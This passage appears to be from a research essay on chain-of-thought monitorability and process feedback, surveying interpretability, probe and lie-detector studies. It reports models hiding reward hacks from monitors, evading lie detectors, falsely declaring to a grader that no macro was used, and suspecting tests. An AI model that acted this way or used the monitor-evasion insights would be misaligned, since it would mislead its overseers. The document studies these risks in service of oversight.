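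On other tasks the model barely used its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the text to hide computation. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed its benefit, and paraphrasing it did little harm, so the benefit seemed to come from what the words meant.

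Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of this test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, were:

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answer after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
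| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of inserted error varied between sets, as only the mathematics problems had their numbers altered. Jia and Mu therefore also altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and the model followed 64.5% of those errors. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than the kind of error.

In the main count, the model ignored the error without comment in 94.5% of the grade-school cases. That figure is less reliable than the ones in the table, because the split between ignored and corrected errors changed a great deal with the instructions given to the judging model. Reaching the right answer despite an error also doesn't prove that the model made no use of the original step. Someone who relied on a correct number in their notes may work it out again if they later find a wrong one in its place.

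Still, the grade-school problems came from GSM8K, the dataset Uesato and colleagues used to compare process and outcome feedback. If their model resembled Gemma, many of the steps people labelled had little effect on its answers. Correct steps would help a pupil reading them, but rewarding those steps would be a weak way to change how the model reached its answers.

All these tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Altering a step in the written reasoning can show whether the text affects the answer, but not how the model produced that text.

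### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it produces text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a network takes to turn one prompt into the next word of its response.

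Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of each layer. It consists of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then draw arrows between features to show how much each contributes to the next. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

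A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt. If aₛ is 3 and w is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. Finally, they delete the features and arrows that matter least to the output.

The result is a hypothesis about the original network, which the researchers test by changing the network's activations. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas activity with activity for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

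For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The researchers found no sign of this method in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. If so, the model could give a wrong explanation without hiding anything.

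The model gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. A model that wrote out the carrying first might have used it to reach the answer. But if an overseer scored the explanation step by step, every step would earn full marks, and the reward would make such explanations more common without teaching the model to carry.

### Working backwards

In another of their cases, the misleading text came before the answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the product 4. The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write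 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer each time.

Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the square root of 64. A wrong suggestion from the user made it hesitate but didn't change the result.

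An overseer with a calculator would catch the false cosine, which is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. However, if the user's answer had been right, working backwards could have produced a correct step, and process feedback would have rewarded it. Altering the text might not expose the problem either. If the researchers had changed 0.8 to 0.6 and the model had then answered 3, this would have shown that the answer depended on the step. It would not have shown that the model originally got 0.8 from the user's suggestion instead of calculating a cosine.

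Attribution graphs leave a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The gaps have several causes:

- The substitute is imperfect. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best substitute predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Researchers add error terms to make up the difference on each prompt, but they can't interpret those terms.
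- The method takes as given the network's attention, which moves information between words. A graph can show that the user's 4 reached the calculation but not why the model used it.
- Deleting the less important parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, along with about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Tens of thousands of arrows can remain.

The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine example. An overseer checking unfamiliar reasoning would not know what to expect, and if a calculation were missing from the graph, that would be weak evidence that the model had not done it. Other researchers can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building such graphs on openly released models, and Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

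Probes require fewer resources but can mislead in other ways. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an inserted error. The probes' measured accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when the researchers improved the labels. The earlier labels had partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had inserted. Changing the activations along the probes' directions mostly did not change the model's behavior.

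### When a model has to write

A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, but a long enough chain of steps that each depend on the one before must pass through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can't go back within the network. The model can feed a late result into the early layers only by writing it down and then reading its own words as input.

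Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. The model might use words in ways people can't decode, though its training on human language makes this unlikely by default. It might write down harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning, and as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, the argument will cover fewer tasks.

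METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. They wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The researchers counted a clue as needing written reasoning if a model had at most a 1% chance of solving it without writing.

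In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to admit that it used the clue. A model that claimed to have seen "multiply 8 and 2" in a dream would pass METR's test if it wrote out the rest of the calculation. Models did not reliably meet Anthropic's standard, even on difficult clues.

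METR argues that an overseer may not need the model to admit that it used a clue. Given only the problem and the model's reasoning and response, OpenAI's o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues the models could solve without writing out their reasoning. But if only 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, then at the same error rates o3 would correctly flag about 99 runs and wrongly flag about 376. The models also needed unusual instructions to use the clues reliably, because they otherwise tended to ignore them.

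*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. When hints were simple, every model gave the hinted answer without disclosing that it had used the hint more often than it would have given that answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5, but it was at most 5 points when hints required calculation. Each model faced only 60 questions, and a model might have ignored a difficult hint because it couldn't solve it, so the result doesn't show that difficulty makes models more candid.

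Dhoot and Hao also found that most models needed written reasoning to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The task has a shortcut, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, dividing 81 and 50 by 4 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. A task that seems to require written reasoning may therefore have an easier solution that the overseer hasn't noticed.

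When models could solve a hint silently, they usually wrote out the solution anyway. Even in the worst combination of model and task, they concealed less than 30% of the hints they followed. Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

### Rewarding steps and judging reasons

Process feedback is therefore more reliable when the steps are hard for the model. If the model can't reach the answer without writing a step, rewarding good steps directly shapes the reasoning that produces the answer. On easy work, the reward may go to a step the model never used. An overseer can check for this by altering a step and rerunning the model to see whether the answer changes, although the cosine example shows that a step can affect the answer and still misrepresent how the model produced that step.

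Scoring reasoning steps can also make them less informative. A model rewarded only for its final answer has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Once an overseer scores the reasoning, training favours whatever the overseer approves of, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the text may then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They still see a case for process supervision, since it might make models reason more safely and help people supervise work whose results are hard to evaluate. They think a small loss of visibility could be worth a large improvement in alignment.

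In debate, the debater's real reasons matter most when the judge can check only part of the argument. If the programmer's confident comments tipped Alice's network towards calling line 41 safe, Bob can refute her point about the website, but Alice can then work backwards from "safe" to another plausible reason. Bob can keep refuting her arguments without ever addressing the comments' influence on her verdict.

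If Bob suspected the comments, he might do better to have a fresh copy of Alice review the code with them deleted. Alice's preliminary reasoning might lead him to do this, since models acknowledged hints there far more often than in their final responses. The judge normally sees only what Alice says in the debate.

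## What developers and evaluators observe in frontier models

Anyone who can run a model can plant a hint in its prompt or alter a step in its written reasoning, but usually only its developer can watch that reasoning change during training. In 2026 Google and OpenAI published some of what they had seen, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported trends from testing new models before release. All three focused mainly on monitoring, in which a monitor, often another language model, reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both to catch bad behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch its bad behaviour. Unlike process feedback, monitoring need not affect the model's reward.

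### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a penalty for taking shortcuts that Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

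Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise applies to their number. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of 126 by the end, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, so the model probably described many of those hacks more briefly or in blander words. An overseer who tracked the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. One who read the reasoning closely would still have learned of nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

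In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty a likely cause of the drop in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the 26% rise in hacking, because reinforcement learning can increase hacking by itself, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in all four pairs of models they compared. With only one small run on each side, these percentages may not be typical.

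Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model's written reasoning could give monitors a great deal of information, but that training the model against a monitor that reads this reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

### Harder problems without written working

Reasoning can also disappear from the text when nobody has penalised it. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

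AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

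This matters for process feedback, which works best on steps the model needs. None of the earlier models could have solved a 20-minute problem silently, so their written working would have been part of how they reached the answer. GPT-6 Astra may not need the working, so an overseer who scores it might be scoring text that the answer didn't depend on. However, a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and in the experiments by Dhoot and Hao, models usually wrote out solutions even when they didn't need to. AISI's figures also cover only mathematics.

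Evaluators can compare finished models, but a developer can also study which parts of training cause the differences between them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Reasoning without writing improved as the perplexity of the base model (the network after pre-training alone) fell.

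Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Pre-training is designed to lower perplexity, so on this evidence better silent reasoning is a by-product of ordinary progress, and developers can't easily avoid it without making their models worse. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected evidence for the same relationship and asked every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI had done. A correlation across successive models is weaker evidence than a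 controlled comparison, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. According to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) and based on reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Such a network passes its activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a word. A 60-layer network that ran 40 of its layers three extra times would do 180 layers' worth of computation per word. This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a model must write down a late result before its early layers can use it, because repeated layers can use that result without any writing.

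Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both the paper by Korbak and colleagues and the one by Wang and colleagues. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the earlier paper recommended that developers report changes of this kind. OpenAI did publish measurements when it released the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by AISI.

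### Control over what the model writes

A model could also write long reasoning that leaves out whatever matters. Researchers use "controllability" to mean a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, and they test it with requests such as reasoning in a different language. If a model can't follow such instructions, it probably can't keep incriminating thoughts out of the text either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* therefore presented poor results on these tests as reassuring.

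By the end of the year, the results were less reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions and had no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

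Part of the apparent trend may come from better testing. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any model available in October 2026, but that nobody knew this when Google released it, because OpenAI's test did not yet exist.

*The First Few Tokens Matter: Understanding Chain-of-Thought Controllability* (2026) leaves open whether models with more control over their chain of thought are harder to monitor. It cites a study in which models' ability to start sentences in a required way predicted how far they obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but their ability to change the case of letters did not. For an overseer who scores reasoning steps, the worry is that a model with more control could more easily write steps she likes without changing how it works.

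### Few comparisons, and selective publication

When AISI finds that a new model can do more without writing out its reasoning, it can't tell which change in training was responsible, because the models it compares differ in size, data and design all at once. OpenAI can vary these separately, but outsiders can't repeat the work. Wang and colleagues call their own two measures imperfect proxies, but they still expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

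Developers also choose what to publish. Google's accident is public because Google noticed it and decided to describe it. Other companies may have made the same mistake and either missed it or not reported it, so one published case doesn't show how common such accidents are. Unflattering reports are somewhat easier to believe, since a company has little reason to invent them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI reported a significant decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

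Models may also write differently under observation. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they knew they were being monitored. Researchers can't assume that a model reasons as openly elsewhere as it does in a test.

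Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Their written reasoning still reveals some serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their written reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is difficult to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

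### Scoring the reasoning or reading it

Process feedback rewards a model for what it writes, but several developers try not to apply it to the reasoning that comes before an answer. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in that reasoning. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for not training the hidden reasoning of its o1 model to follow company policy. Korbak and colleagues warned that written reasoning may become less faithful once an overseer scores it.

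Supporters of process feedback can reply that when results come too late, as with Ought's long-range forecasts, an overseer who leaves the reasoning unscored has too little to reward. Scoring the steps would at least let her discourage reasoning she can see is unsound. If she may only read the reasoning, she has to correct the problem another way, such as by repairing the tests the model was exploiting.

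Even using a model's reasoning only to repair flawed tests isn't entirely neutral. If a developer repairs each flaw she reads about in the reasoning, the flaws that remain will tend to be those the model exploits without comment, and training will go on rewarding their use. The effect is weaker than that of a direct penalty, because admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward in the episode where it happens.

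Under GRPO, rewarding sound steps is not in itself safer than penalising bad thoughts, because training depends only on the differences between scores for attempts at the same problem. If two attempts score 1 for sound reasoning and the other two score 0, the first pair is half a point above the average and the second is half a point below. Scoring the first pair 0 and the second −1 gives the same differences and therefore the same training.

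The important difference is in what the model must write to earn a good score. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets 1 point if the program passes its tests. An honest repair passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits the tests always passes. One overseer deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Another adds half a point for a sound series of steps. With these invented numbers, the model can expect:

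| What the model does | Tests only | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Bonus for sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest repair and writes out the steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Takes the shortcut and explains nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Takes the shortcut but writes the steps of an honest repair | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The penalty makes admitting a shortcut the worst choice and leaves the reward for silent cheating unchanged. The bonus works better because the honest repair now earns more than either an open or a silent shortcut. But the model earns the most by cheating and writing steps it didn't follow. Few models will be able to fake their steps this way if writing convincing ones is as hard as making the repair, but it will be easier for a model that can do more of its work silently.

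An overseer can check a step like "cancel the two sixes" against the rules of arithmetic, regardless of how the model came to write it, but she has no such check for a statement of intention like "I will fix this properly". The experiments by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues scored mathematical steps, so they are little evidence that scoring statements about a model's plans would work well.

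*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should instead train written reasoning to be informative, so that a monitor can predict from it what the model's output will be like. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour in models that had not been altered in this way. In the repair example, a bonus for accurate reasoning would favour the first two rows equally. It would help the overseer find the shortcut but would not discourage the model from taking it, so she would still need to penalise the shortcut in the finished program.

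A developer could therefore score the steps of a proof or code review that the model submits and leave its preliminary reasoning unscored. The same weights produce both, so training on one may still change the other. In Google's comparison run, mentions of hacking held steady once the thoughts were no longer visible, which is mildly encouraging for this approach, although it was one small run. The approach would also give less protection as models write down less of their reasoning. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning, and some developers already use monitors that read activations.

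## Experiments that give overseers evidence from inside the model

Several research teams have given an overseer, or a program standing in for one, evidence from a model's activations and measured what that evidence added. Most used small models and tasks whose right answers they knew. Their results show that activations contain useful information that the text leaves out or the model fails to report, but also that training on this information can teach a model to evade the tool that reads it.

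### Wrong steps in the graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to recognise faulty reasoning steps from the computation that produced them. They built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote while solving problems. They summarised each graph with measurements such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct. The measurements describe the graph's structure but not what its features represent.

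The table shows the percentage chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best method using output probabilities | Best probe | Graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 69.6 |
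| Grade-school word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 57.0 |

The graphs contain information about errors that simple probes missed. But on the word problems, an overseer who wanted to catch 95% of the wrong steps would get false alarms on about 80% of the correct ones, so the classifier would spare her only about a fifth of the checking. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation to be a practical checker, and they did not use it as a reward.

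They also did not compare the graph classifier with a checker that reads the step. A short program labelled the arithmetic steps by redoing the sums, and a larger language model labelled the word problems by reading them, so the classifier was trained to reproduce labels that an overseer could already get from the text. It would be more valuable for steps that nobody can judge by reading, but it needs labelled examples to learn from, and it transferred poorly from one kind of problem to another.

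A graph can also help explain an error. When Llama evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7. The graph showed unusually strong activity in a feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Checking the answer with a calculator would have revealed the error but not which part of the model's computation to change.

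### Rewarding what a probe reads

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used evidence from inside a model as a reward in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally requires a capable model with web search. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

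During training, the probes first picked out claims that were probably false. The model then had to decide, in a separate exchange, whether to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes estimated whether the correction or withdrawal had succeeded, and the reward was

legibility × relevance × the probe's estimate,

where the original Gemma judged the first two by reading the response. This is close to process feedback, because the reward applies to individual claims and not to the answer as a whole.

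The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, about 10 disappeared because training made the model more accurate. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful from then on. A further 13 were corrected or withdrawn. For each correction, the system generated 32 versions and used the probes to choose among them. Most of the improvement therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training. Even without this training, Gemma hallucinated roughly 30% less with the same monitor and inserted corrections.

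The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not improve by saying less. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

Another of their comparisons bears more directly on whether an overseer gains by looking inside the model. The researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim, then chose the best one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations can be used to rank the corrections well, even though Gemma can't produce that ranking when asked. Part of the advantage may come from the labels, because the probes were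 trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma graded without that training.

Gemini also provided the final measurements, so any errors it made consistently would not show up in them. The researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

To discourage the model from learning to fool the probes, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processed the trained model's text, and the probes read the copy's activations. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not just its own activations. It might still have found wording that misled the frozen copy. The researchers saw no sign of this after 360 training steps, but they think it could happen with more training.

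A frozen copy is also limited for informed oversight because it can reveal what the original model knew about a piece of text, but not what the trained model has learned since. If a code-reviewing model learned about a new kind of security flaw during training, a probe on the frozen copy might find nothing suspicious when the model deliberately left such a flaw out of its review.

### An alarm for lies

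When people prefer a false claim to the truth, a model may also make that claim even though it internally represents it as false. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a lie detector flags such lies for the people who label training data.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one, an assistant has a log showing that its company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened, one response admits the incident and the other denies it. For the lie detector, they used 5% of the data to train a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

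No people took part in the labelling. Cundy and Gleave simulated labellers who valued a truthful response at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. The probability that a labeller preferred the truth was

e^(value of truth) / (e^(value of truth) + e^(value of lie)),

so the labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The detector affected training only through these choices.

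With these values, it is surprising that lying was ever the better strategy when the detector worked reasonably well. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q on average, while telling the truth always earns 1. Honesty should therefore earn more whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At 70%, lying would earn an average of −0.1.

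But when the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the data, the models that Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their responses. GRPO reinforces sampled responses that score well, so a model that happens to phrase a lie in a way the detector misses will do so more often. The detector was accurate enough on average, but the models had learned to predict its mistakes, and Arbital's condition for informed oversight rules this out.

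Training on a fixed set of responses was much safer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of prepared responses and never tries out its own. Three of the trained models show the contrast:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

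The other important factor was how far the model could move from its starting point. GRPO maximised

R − β × D,

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high β brought deception close to zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. At very low values, the model answered every question with the same cautious template, filling in a few words from the context. The reference model had started out fairly honest, so staying close to it meant staying honest. The same penalty would offer less protection if the starting model were already deceptive.

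Cundy and Gleave recommend training on prepared responses, with a strong penalty for drift and a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. They doubt that all three would be practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models have been reducing the drift penalty. Larger models may be easier for a detector to read, but they may also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, giving GRPO a more accurate prediction of the labellers' rewards generally led to more deception.

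Simulated labellers also leave out the hardest part of the overseer's job. In the experiment, they always assessed a lie correctly once an alarm was raised. A person reviewing the code on line 41 would still have to find out what was wrong with the reassurance about digits. She might dismiss the alarm, or trust it when it was false, as people trusted the displayed verdicts in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

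### Turning activations into text

A lie detector produces one number, which doesn't show what the model was thinking about, so researchers have built tools that describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training requires examples with known answers, which are hard to obtain for thoughts that nobody has identified.

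Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn without such answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. The first copy receives one activation, the list of numbers at one layer for one word or part of a word, and writes a short explanation of it. The second receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the numbers. According to Anthropic, nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate. Instead, they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

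If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²].

A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies first train on ordinary summaries of the text that produced the activations, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After the main training, the tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

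The two copies could develop a private code, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the explanation means what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

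A useful explanation can still contain false statements. For example, one explanation included the false claim that a source text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. The researchers often found such errors, and further training did not make them less common. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the source text, because there is nothing comparable against which to check claims about what the model believes.

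One indirect way to check an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, and the tool's explanation suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the edit worked only about half the time.

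In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applying the resulting difference to the model made odd numbers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just making a particular word more likely.

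These tools have also revealed things an overseer would want to know when scoring work. An early version of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model, had to write a program without macros, which are a kind of reusable shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. A careful reader could have found the macro. According to the tools' explanations, the model was also thinking about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead it, though it wrote none of this down. An overseer who knew this could treat the macro as an attempt to deceive her rather than a slip, and correct the model accordingly.

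Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if the tool's explanation of any of those words mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never expressed it in writing. Making the questions more realistic tended to lower the rate. But in an evaluation that gave Opus an opportunity to blackmail someone, the tool found suspicion less often than Opus expressed it in writing, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response. The rates are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious.

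The reliability of such a tool also depends on how people use it. When the researchers trained versions that answer questions, as LatentQA does, rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. The question can also suggest a plausible answer for the tool to make up, such as when someone asks whether a model thought the user was Russian. An explanation that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence.

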